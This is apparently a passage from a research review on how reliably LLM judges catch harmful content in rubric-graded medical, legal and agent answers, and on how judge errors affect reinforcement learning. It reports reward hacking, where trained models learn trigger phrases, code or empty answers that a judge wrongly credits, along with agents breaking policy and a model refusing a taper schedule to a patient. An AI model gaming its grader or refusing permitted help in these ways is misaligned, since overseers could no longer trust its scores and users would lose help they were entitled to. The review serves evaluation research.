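It is unclear how well the longer explanation works. Chen and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts on answers to 50 questions. The judge agreed with the experts on 79.4% of verdicts, but this figure combines positive and negative criteria, so it doesn't show how often the judge made polarity mistakes.

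### Other reasons for missed violations

A judge can read a negative criterion correctly and still miss the violation, and one reason is that it may not know the relevant fact. Positive criteria usually supply the fact. In a sample from *RubricHub*, a patient's foot turns red after ankle surgery. One criterion requires the answer to explain that gravity and changes in circulation are the likely cause, so the judge only has to find that explanation.

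Some negative criteria are equally specific. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that wrongly suggests antibiotics for a viral infection. But a criterion such as "provides clearly wrong or misleading information" does not specify the error, so the judge has to know enough medicine or law to recognize it. HealthBench contains both kinds, and Agnoli and colleagues report results separately for its general criteria about factual errors and its penalties for specific inaccurate or harmful content.

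The violation may also be one clause in a long and otherwise good answer. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this by adding one invented sentence to the end of a customer-support agent's correct reply. One told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the records. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, saw the full record of the agent's work and had instructions to check each step. It missed 41 of the 50 invented sentences.

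The judge discussed the reply in its explanations for 39 of the 41 misses, so it had not simply skipped it. In 11 of the misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. These results come from one model and only four sentences, but they suggest that a judge can notice a claim without checking it against the evidence.

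Violations are also rare in ordinary answers. A developer who adjusts a judge's prompt on a typical sample will see few of them, and a judge that tends to answer "not met" can look excellent on that sample. To get enough cases, researchers usually provoke violations with difficult questions or plant errors themselves, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### Human rights violations in reasonable-sounding answers

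Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) report unusually complete figures on detection in *UDHRBench*. They wrote 1,124 questions to test whether models respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, collected answers from four models, and labeled all 4,496 answers. Most of the bad answers used arguments about efficiency, risk or science to reach a prohibited conclusion, and few rejected a right openly. For example, ChatGPT argued that the state may accept a death row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments, because doing so respects the prisoner's autonomy.

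Four judges then classified each answer as aligned or misaligned with the Declaration. The researchers excluded answers with a mixed label, leaving 1,098 misaligned and 2,258 aligned answers. In the table, "misaligned" counts as a violation, and the figures are based on the paper's confusion matrices for the prompt that mentioned human rights principles but gave no examples.

| Judge | Violations caught | Clean answers flagged | Youden's J |
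|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 9% | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% | 7% | 0.72 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 26% | 1% | 0.25 |

Three of the judges do fairly well, at about the level of the safety judge that Collot and colleagues tested, which had a recall of 76%. Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, missed about three quarters of the violations. Its safety filter also blocked about a third of the answers, disproportionately the misaligned ones. With four examples added to the prompt, Fanar's recall rose to 45%.

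Grok, Gemini and Fanar were more likely to misjudge a violation than a clean answer under all three prompts that Raad and colleagues tried. GPT-4o-mini was close to balanced. Rates are a better comparison than counts here because there were twice as many clean answers as violations. Raad and colleagues write that Grok, Gemini and Fanar had more misses than false alarms under every prompt, but their table shows that Gemini had 189 misses and 224 false alarms under the shortest one.

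False alarms could still outnumber misses in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained a violation and Gemini's rates stayed the same, it would miss about 9 violations and wrongly flag about 82 clean answers.

Many of the mixed answers affirmed a right and then supported a policy that undermines it. A criterion such as "supports a policy that violates a right" would count these as violations. GPT-4o-mini chose "aligned" for 38% of the 711 mixed answers, Gemini for 45%, Grok for 53% and Fanar for 91%, so recall would probably be lower on a set that included them. Another weakness is that the two people who labeled the answers also wrote the questions. They agreed on 82% of a sample of 270 answers that both of them labeled.

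### Faults in an agent's work

When an AI agent acts on a user's behalf, the harmful step may not appear in its final message. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They compared the findings of human reviewers, who read its conversations in full, with those of the automated quality check. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In another, covering 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. Its estimated detection rate across all batches is about 18%.

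This low figure reflects the design of the check more than the judge's ability. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and the check did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug, but none of these notes led to a failed check. Of the notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice.

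In one scenario, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms the order. The rubric had no safety category, so this too went under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, which does not establish that each note was correct, so the judge's recall remains unknown. The case shows that, in any rubric, a fault lowers the score only if a criterion describes it and the verdict on that criterion counts toward the score.

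Detection was also low for faults that left the outcome correct. Mohammadi planted one fault in each of 300 support conversations and kept another 100 clean. The outcome was still right in 175 of the faulty conversations, for example when the agent paid a correct refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible. The 14-billion-parameter judge, shown only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged 45% of those 175 conversations.

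Even that 45% overstates what the judge detected, because it also flagged 33% of the clean conversations. Mohammadi paired each faulty conversation with the clean one it came from and subtracted the flagging rate for clean conversations from the rate for faulty ones. The difference, Youden's J on matched pairs, was only 0.05. Most of the faults didn't change the final reply, so in those cases the judge received identical text for the faulty and clean versions. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean conversations. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 conversations, so its recall was 99% but its J was about zero.

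Judges do worse on some errors that agents make on their own. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 airline and retail conversations, and two people labeled 120 of them. In 11 of those 120, the agent changed the database against company policy, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. A GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. The strongest judge passed 6 without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

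The GPT-4.1 mini judge was extremely lenient in general. When weighted to represent all the conversations, Im's figures imply that the agent mishandled the task in about 43% of them and that the judge passed about 92% of those. However, the judge had to give a single verdict on each conversation. A negative criterion describing the forbidden action might have helped it detect the problem, but the experiment did not include one.

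*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides the best evidence on medical actions. The study took correct logs of AI agents working with electronic health records and planted one error in each of 416 copies. The errors included actions on the wrong patient, doses ten times too high or too low, and skipped laboratory checks. Six open-weight judges graded the faulty and clean versions separately. The table shows the judges' average performance as they received more information, with instructions to check each step.

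| What the judge saw | J when the error left the final answer unchanged | J when it changed the answer | Clean records flagged | Most dangerous errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | -0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
| Also the data returned by the health record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

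Judges that saw only the final answer caught 79% of the most dangerous errors, but this was because they flagged so many records, and they could not tell faulty records from clean ones. Judges that also saw the agent's actions missed none of these errors but still flagged 39% of clean records. The judges became reliable only when they could compare the actions with the patient's data.

Misreported clinical values were the hardest errors to detect. Showing judges the agent's reasoning lowered J on these errors by 0.18, possibly because a confident account of a wrong value makes it more believable. The medically trained MedGemma 27B did worse than Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size, and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

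These results are limited mainly because only 12 of the 416 errors were in the most dangerous group, and because Ghafouri assigned the levels of harm by rule, without review by clinicians. Planted errors like these are also fairly clear-cut, whereas bad advice to a patient can be a matter of degree.

### Comparisons with clinicians

Among studies of medical answers, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) comes closest to testing a single negative criterion. GPT-5.4 nano judged whether answers were unsafely overconfident, meaning that they gave a definite diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information and without saying so. Three physicians rated a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

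In the first sample of 120 answers, the judge called 44% unsafe and the majority of physicians called 6.7% unsafe. That was too few unsafe answers to measure recall, so Afrasyab added 72 answers to types of questions and prompts that were more likely to produce unsafe ones. The physicians could rate 66 of these. The judge caught all 6 answers that most physicians considered unsafe, and 7 of the 8 that at least one physician did. It also flagged 45% of the answers that the majority considered safe, so its J was about 0.55.

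The judge rarely missed a violation but raised many false alarms, the opposite of the pattern in Raad and colleagues' data. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, was much less likely to call answers unsafe. In a separate sample, two physicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4 nano had flagged and Claude had cleared, and they agreed with Claude on all of them. Claude's recall is unknown because the answers it graded in the sample of 72 included only one that the physicians considered unsafe.

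Other medical studies suggest errors in both directions without measuring missed violations directly:

- In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 61 of 88 conversations "Strong", while human annotators settled on 42. Any answer that enabled or endorsed something dangerous should have been rated "Weak", so the extra "Strong" ratings may include missed violations. The study concludes that its rates of unsafe answers are probably too low.
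- In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, every judge tested gave lower scores than the physicians did. A judge could do this and still miss violations, if it was strict enough about the positive criteria.
- At the Mayo Clinic, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges with surgical patients. Its sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%, but for whether a response was correct, which does not separate dangerous errors from harmless ones.

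Many comparisons report only overall agreement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes an earlier study in which five open-source judges agreed with human annotators on 68% to 99% of safety labels for 270 medical questions. If unsafe answers are rare, a judge can reach agreement that high and still miss many of them. Yan and colleagues had two physicians check their judge on 292 criteria, and Agnoli and colleagues checked theirs on 3,000 HealthBench cases, but both used a macro-F1 that combines positive and negative criteria.

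None of these studies reports recall for the negative criteria of a medical rubric alone, so we do not know what share of the dangerous statements in HealthBench answers a typical judge misses. Measuring it would take a fairly large sample. Afrasyab's 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 61% to 100% because it is based on only 6 unsafe answers, all of which were caught. To estimate a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 real violations. If 6.7% of answers contained one, as in Afrasyab's first sample, physicians would have to read about 2,000 answers to find them.

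## Is a missed harmful statement the most costly error?

Missing a harmful statement is often the most serious error a judge can make, but because the harm can be severe, not because the criterion carries negative points. Crediting an answer for urgent advice it leaves out can be just as dangerous. Each false alarm usually does less harm, but false alarms can outnumber missed violations and favor unhelpfully cautious answers.

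### Why a missed violation may be the worst error

A missed harmful statement is arguably the worst error because it can hurt the people who read the answers. If a judge overlooks a dangerous dose, a developer may release a model that recommends such doses, and a patient may take one. Failing to recognize a correct diagnosis only makes the answer look worse than it is. Because the harm comes from decisions people base on the score, a missed harmful statement does more harm in a test that decides whether a hospital will use a model than in a ranking that few people act on.

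A high total score can also hide a safety failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any weighted average. Suppose safety has 20% of the weight. One system scores 1 on everything else but 0 on safety, so its average is 0.8. Another scores 0.7 on everything, including safety. The unsafe system ranks first even though every individual score is correct. The paper proposes checking the safety requirement first and using the average only to rank the systems that pass. This check also fails if the judge misses a violation, because the safety score is then wrong.

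Finally, the penalty may be the only criterion in the rubric that covers a particular danger. Agnoli and colleagues' study of Google's AI summaries shows that a general criterion is a poor substitute. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The judge found at least one such claim in 22.2% of the summaries. Among summaries that had passed a general check for factual errors, Agnoli and colleagues found that 28% contained one. If the judge had missed the specific claims too, those summaries would have lost no points for them.

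### Severity tiers

Negative criteria cover both trivial and dangerous faults. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 92 questions about lung cancer, separates these criteria into four tiers.

| Tier | Type of fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Irrelevant content | An off-topic or overly generic passage | Small deduction |
| S2 | An error that does not change the recommendation | A mistake in the supporting facts | Larger deduction |
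| S3 | An inferior recommendation | A second-line treatment when a first-line one is clearly appropriate | Larger still |
| S4 | A dangerous recommendation | A drug the patient must not take, or a wrong dose | The whole score becomes 0 |

Suppose an answer earns 90% of the positive points but recommends a drug the patient must not take. Its correct score is 0, but it scores 0.9 if the judges miss the recommendation and find no other faults. Scoring such answers 0 also makes false alarms more serious, because a mistaken S4 verdict lowers a sound answer's score from 0.9 to 0. Questions in GAPS have about two S4 criteria on average. If the judges wrongly flagged each of these in 2% of clean answers, about 4% of clean answers would score 0.

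In GAPS, three judges vote on each criterion. They count an S2, S3 or S4 fault as present if the answer endorses the unsafe content, implies it or fails to refute it. This rule is broader than the grading prompts described earlier, which gave judges reasons to excuse implied harm. Five clinicians agreed with 90% of the verdicts, but that figure includes the positive criteria and all the tiers, so the judges' recall on S4 faults is unknown.

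A few verdicts can determine a model's safety record. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 triggered 3.3% of S4 criteria on factual questions and 25% on questions that required inference from incomplete evidence. These rates work out to about 3 of 91 criteria and 4 of 16. If the judge had missed one of those four violations, the second rate would have been 19%.

Other systems also avoid averaging severe faults with other qualities. *Doctor-R1* (2025), a model trained to question patients, received a large penalty for unsafe advice no matter how well it did otherwise. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a rule that uses the safety judge's score as the final score if it is at or below a threshold, and otherwise averages the scores of all three judges. These rules prevent good qualities from outweighing a danger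 the judge notices, but they don't help when the judge overlooks one.

Some benchmarks go to the other extreme and weight every criterion equally. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 unweighted criteria. Its main score gives no credit for the first nine criteria an answer meets and 1/21 of the total for each one after that. Each criterion falsely credited above that threshold therefore adds about 4.8 points out of 100, whether it concerns a lethal drug interaction or a minor detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect the severity of errors, and leave weighted criteria and explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

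### The effective penalty

A heavy weight deters harmful answers only to the extent that the judge can tell them from clean ones. Let *w* be the weight of a negative criterion, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. An answer with the violation receives *wr* points from this criterion on average, and a clean answer receives *wf*. The expected gap between them is

*wr* - *wf* = *w*(*r* - *f*) = *wJ*

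where *J* is Youden's J. We can call *wJ* the effective penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same factor for training with rewards of 1 and 0, where J is the difference in expected reward between a good answer and a bad one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such rewards, also finds that J scales the training signal.

If a criterion is worth -8 points and the judge has a recall of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, a harmful answer loses 4 points on average and a clean answer loses 0.8. J, the recall minus the false alarm rate, is 0.4, so the average gap between the two answers is 3.2 points, the same as for a criterion worth -3.2 with a perfect judge.

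This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the harmful answer also meets a criterion worth +5 that the clean answer does not, perhaps because it gives more specific instructions. The judge is much better at grading this criterion, with a J of 0.9.

| | True difference (harmful minus clean) | Expected judged difference |
|---|---|---|
| Negative criterion, -8 | -8 | -8 × 0.4 = -3.2 |
| Positive criterion, +5 | +5 | +5 × 0.9 = +4.5 |
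| Total | -3 | +1.3 |

The harmful answer should rank 3 points below the clean one, but on average the judge puts it 1.3 points ahead. To keep the right order, the judge would need a J above 4.5/8, or about 0.56, on the negative criterion. With a false alarm rate of 0.1, that means a recall above 0.66. In the human rights test described earlier, GPT-4o-mini's J of 0.79 would be high enough, but Fanar's 0.25 would not.

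The ranking of a single pair is less certain than the average suggests. If the judge's errors are independent and it errs 5% of the time in each direction on the positive criterion, the harmful answer ranks first in about 50% of gradings, the clean answer in 45%, and they tie in the rest. But the errors may not be independent. A recall of 0.5 could mean that the judge always catches one type of dangerous advice and never catches another. The second type would then receive no penalty, however many times the grading was repeated.

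The derivation applies equally to positive criteria. A criterion worth +8 with a J of 0.4 acts like one worth +3.2. Negative criteria are at a disadvantage only if the judge is worse at grading them, or if its errors on them do more harm.

### Severity and sign

Any negative criterion can be reworded as a positive one, so the sign alone doesn't determine how serious an error is. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that improves rubrics during training, includes an example rubric where "Avoid harmful medical advice" is worth +1, so false credit on this positive criterion can hide harmful advice. The same rubric deducts 0.75 for refusing a harmless medical question without offering next steps or a specific reason. A judge that misses this violation fails to penalize an answer that is unhelpful but not dangerous.

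Some benchmarks already separate severity from the sign of a criterion's weight. In the rubrics of Yan and colleagues, weights of +10 and -10 both mark details that a patient's life may depend on. *MOREBENCH* uses +3 for "critically important" and -3 for "critically detrimental".

The objection is right about how much an error matters, but a criterion's sign is still a rough guide to severity. In MOREBENCH, 64% of negative criteria have the heaviest weight, compared with 36% of positive ones. The sign can also change how much an error affects the score. The GAPS rule that sets a score to zero applies only to negative criteria, so an answer that failed a positive version of an S4 criterion would lose only some of its points.

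However, a developer who checked the judge only on negative criteria would overlook most of the serious criteria. MOREBENCH has about six times as many criteria weighted +3 as -3. If the judge gives false credit on a +3 criterion, the answer may lack something essential.

### Harm by omission

Suppose a user describes stroke symptoms, and the answer suggests booking a doctor's appointment. The rubric has a criterion worth +8, "advises emergency care". A judge that accepts the appointment as close enough raises the score by 8 points, the same amount as if it had missed a dangerous dose worth -8. A user who follows the answer may lose hours in which treatment could have helped.

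*aipsy-judge* (2026) reports an actual case of this kind. A reply to a user at risk of self-harm did not escalate the situation enough, and the study considered it the most dangerous item in its test set. The reply still averaged fairly good marks for empathy and crisis handling across several AI judges. The study traces this to one judge, Gemini, which overlooked the danger and raised the average with marks that were too lenient.

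*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of harm by omission and harm by commission. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, along with 1,000 variants. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24, whether they are omissions or commissions.

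Across the 24 main systems, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of these errors. If dangerous omissions are this common, a judge has many chances to give false credit for essential advice that an answer left out.

Some of the omissions may be false penalties by the judge. Wu and colleagues found that their judge was very strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it. Many omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might supply. But the judge agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, so its strictness probably does not explain the whole imbalance.

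The balance differs in answers to the public. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries. Of 128 conversations the researchers coded for risk, 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice and 56 lacked a needed referral to a professional. The first group includes advice without necessary safety warnings, so some of its harm also came from omission.

Missing content caused 89% of the lost accuracy points in Google's summaries, but lost points don't measure danger. Agnoli and colleagues' figures imply that about 21 of the 413 summaries for emergency questions failed to refer the user urgently enough, while about 458 summaries made a specific claim that physicians had warned against. A judge grading these summaries therefore had far more chances to miss a harmful statement than to give false credit for a missing emergency referral.

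A defender of the original argument could reply that harmful advice leaves a reader worse off than no answer would, whereas an omission leaves the reader where they started. Wu and colleagues' results offer some support, since doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following any of the models' advice. But the reply fails when an incomplete answer reassures someone who would otherwise have sought help.

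Other medical rubrics penalize harmful advice somewhat more than dangerous omissions. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses a penalty of 3.0 for recommending something the patient's condition rules out, 2.0 for missing a safety warning sign and 1.5 for underestimating severity. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 1 out of 5 for directly contraindicated treatment and 2 for omitting an essential safety caveat. These values reflect the designers' judgment rather than measured injury, but both rubrics treat a dangerous omission as more than a minor loss of quality.

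A safety score that counts only harmful statements can miss harmful omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored models separately for harm by commission (0 to 3) and harm by omission (0 to 4) on 60 scenarios designed to bring caution and helpfulness into conflict. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average for commission, 0.09, but the second highest of six models for omission, 1.13. Much of the omission score came from blank outputs, which look perfectly safe on the commission scale because they contain no harmful statements. Without them, the omission score was 0.64.

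Omissions can also escape notice when the judge follows its rubric. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, found some harm by omission in 551 answers. Gemini 3 Flash used a different rubric and gave 477 of these a score of 0. Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras attributes the difference to a rule in Gemini's rubric that caps the omission score at 1 if the answer offers at least one workable next step. A better judge would not fix this, because the rubric counts a refusal with a referral as nearly harmless.

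The original claim is therefore too narrow. The most dangerous error is false credit on any criterion where failure could cause severe harm, whether the answer includes dangerous advice or leaves out essential advice.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms can make an evasive answer rank above a useful one. Suppose one answer gives a correct dose and another avoids the subject. Giving the correct dose meets a criterion worth 2 points, and the judge applies that criterion with a J of 0.9, so the useful answer gains an expected advantage of 1.8 points. The rubric also deducts 8 points for a dangerous dose. If the judge wrongly flags 30% of correct doses but never flags an answer without one, the useful answer loses 2.4 points on average, more than it gained. The evasive answer scores higher on average whenever the false alarm rate on correct doses exceeds 22.5%. Such rates are possible,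 since the judge that Afrasyab tested flagged 45% of safe answers as unsafely overconfident.

Gringras compares excessive caution in AI to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In a 2005 survey that he cites, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in high-risk specialties said they practiced it. A model could become overcautious in a similar way if its training punished harmful statements heavily and omissions lightly. False alarms would make this more likely, because even correct advice would then risk a penalty.

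One of his scenarios may be an example of such caution. A patient who takes 6 mg of the sedative alprazolam a day has ten days of pills left and cannot see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, although it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

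The right answer is debatable, because ten days is too short for a safe full taper and no guideline validates the benchmark's own schedule. A rubric could reasonably penalize either the refusal or the schedule. The study also does not establish that training caused the difference, because Gringras did not observe or change how any model was trained. The results did not support his prediction that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors.

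Needless caution can also be harmful. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) classes raising alarm over a normal result, or urging emergency care for a marginal one, as a safety fault. Wu and colleagues give a simplified example in which an emergency room referral for an uncomplicated urinary tract infection is an inappropriate action.

For severe harms, it is usually plausible that one missed danger does more damage than one false alarm, but the number of errors matters too. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain a violation, the judge with a recall of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 misses 25 violations and raises 95 false alarms. The missed violations do more total damage only if each does more than 3.8 times as much damage as a false alarm.

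Whether missed harmful statements are the worst error depends on how much harm the caution resulting from false alarms does. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one but only 3 times as much as a moderate one. If each missed statement led to severe harm and each false alarm to mild harm, the missed statements would do far more harm in total. If each false alarm led to moderate harm instead, the false alarms would do slightly more. These weights give only a rough indication, because Wu and colleagues chose them to keep the ranking of models stable, not from data on patient outcomes.

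## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's errors?

Random errors in a judge's verdicts mostly slow training. False credit that a model can learn to trigger is more dangerous, because training makes it more common. The model may then stop improving or get worse. False penalties usually do less damage, although a model may change its behavior in unwanted ways to avoid them.

### Group-relative training

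Most of the studies below use group-relative reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments), and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

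The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so a judge's error affects training only if it changes some scores in the group more than others. If the judge wrongly credits "advises urgent care" in all 16 answers, the error cancels out, but the model has no reason to start giving that advice. If the judge wrongly credits it in only four answers, those four gain an advantage, and the model learns to write more answers like them.

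### Random errors and Youden's J

The theory is simplest when every answer is either right or wrong and the reward is 1 or 0. False credit then means giving a wrong answer a reward of 1, and false penalty means giving a right answer 0. Suppose a judge randomly gives false credit to 30% of wrong answers and false penalty to 10% of right ones. The average reward is then 0.9 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The difference, 0.6, is the judge's Youden's J.

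Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this signal but not its direction. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are right, the judge above rewards 60% of all answers. σ is then √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, and the gap is 1.22. A perfect judge would produce a gap of 2, so the errors leave about 61% of the signal.

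The paper then derives an equation for *p*, the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. In its simplest form, with η for the learning rate, it is

rate of change of *p* = -η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 - *p*)²

Training makes wrong answers rarer when J is positive and has no systematic effect when J is zero. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward than right ones, so the model gets worse. The last factor is zero when *p* is 1, so the model cannot learn from a question that it never answers correctly.

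To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then changed some of the results at random. The table shows the share of new problems the model solved after training, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| J | False credit (share of wrong programs) | False penalty (share of right programs) | Problems solved |
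|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| -0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results fit the three regimes. The paper also argues that random errors affect only how fast the model learns, not its "fate", meaning that the model eventually reaches the same final performance with any judge whose J is positive. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every run ended after two passes through the problems, when the scores were still far apart.

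The theory has an exception when developers add a KL penalty, as they often do, to discourage the model from moving too far from its original behavior. Training then settles at a point that depends on J, so extra training cannot fully make up for a worse judge.

Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. A Qwen model reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of questions had inverted rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted slower learning rather than collapse.

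On a rubric, J scales each criterion's weight separately, as with the effective penalty in the previous section. But all the criteria share one standard deviation, so random errors on one criterion can also weaken the signal from the others.

### Why the same J gave different results

In the two rows of the table with a J of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points when all the judge's errors were false penalties and 1.8 when they were all false credit. *Checking the Checkers* cites this result as evidence that false credit does more harm than false penalty at equal J.

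The standard deviation in the equation can explain most of the difference. At the start of training, when the model solved 12.8% of problems, a judge that rejected 70% of right programs and accepted no wrong ones would have rewarded only 3.8% of all programs. A judge that accepted all right programs and 70% of wrong ones would have rewarded 74%. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.44, so J/σ is 1.56 for the first judge and 0.68 for the second, compared with 2.99 for a perfect judge. The equation predicts that learning starts at about 52% and 23% of the speed with a perfect judge. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the gain with a perfect judge.

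The same calculation gives the opposite result for a stronger model. If the model solved 87.2% of problems, the two standard deviations would swap, and false penalties would slow learning more than false credit would. *Rate or Fate?* similarly predicts faster progress at the end of training without false penalties. It presents the experiment as support for this prediction, but the run without false penalties did worse. The experiment tested a model that failed most of the time, so it does not show that random false credit is generally worse.

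### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The theory above assumes that a judge is equally likely to credit any wrong answer. In practice, a judge may credit wrong answers that have a particular feature, such as a confident opening or a mention of the right topic. Answers with that feature then score higher, and training makes the feature more common.

J can therefore change during training. Suppose a judge rewards every answer that contains a certain phrase and otherwise makes no errors. If 5% of wrong answers contain the phrase before training, a test of the judge at that point would give a false credit rate of 5% and a J of 0.95. If the model then learns to use the phrase in every answer, the false credit rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero.

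Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors in a setting where they knew every correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and added one error at a time to a perfect checker. With the perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
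|---|---|
| Random false credit (20%) or random false penalty (50%) | Delay |
| False penalty for right answers with a common formatting mark | Delay |
| False penalty for right answers in English | Longer delay |
| False credit for wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| False credit for answers containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| False credit for answers containing "python" | Collapse |

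The models recovered from the systematic false penalties by avoiding what triggered them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, almost no right answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. After that, both improved at arithmetic. A developer who wanted clear answers in English would still consider this a failure, so "delay" describes only the effect on accuracy.

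False credit for nearly correct answers, by contrast, stopped the model's accuracy from improving but didn't lower it. By about step 50, the checker was rewarding almost every wrong answer. All the answers in a group then had the same score, which left the model with little to learn from.

The two trigger words show why some false credit causes a collapse. With "Certainly", the model put the word before its usual calculation. With "python", it wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, and then gave an arbitrary number as the result. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

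To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the answers that contain the trigger, score them with the perfect checker, and average their advantages. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. They then trained OLMo with many different three-word triggers and found four patterns:

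- A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.
- A common trigger with a positive one led to a plateau.
- A rare trigger with a positive one spread along with correct answers, and also led to a plateau.
- A rare trigger with a negative one became even rarer and did little harm.

A judge's initial error rate therefore poorly predicts how training turns out. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

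Using a perfect checker on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Similar failures have occurred with judges that researchers had not altered. *Checking the Checkers* reports one case in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another case, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, usually because the model learned to submit empty answers.

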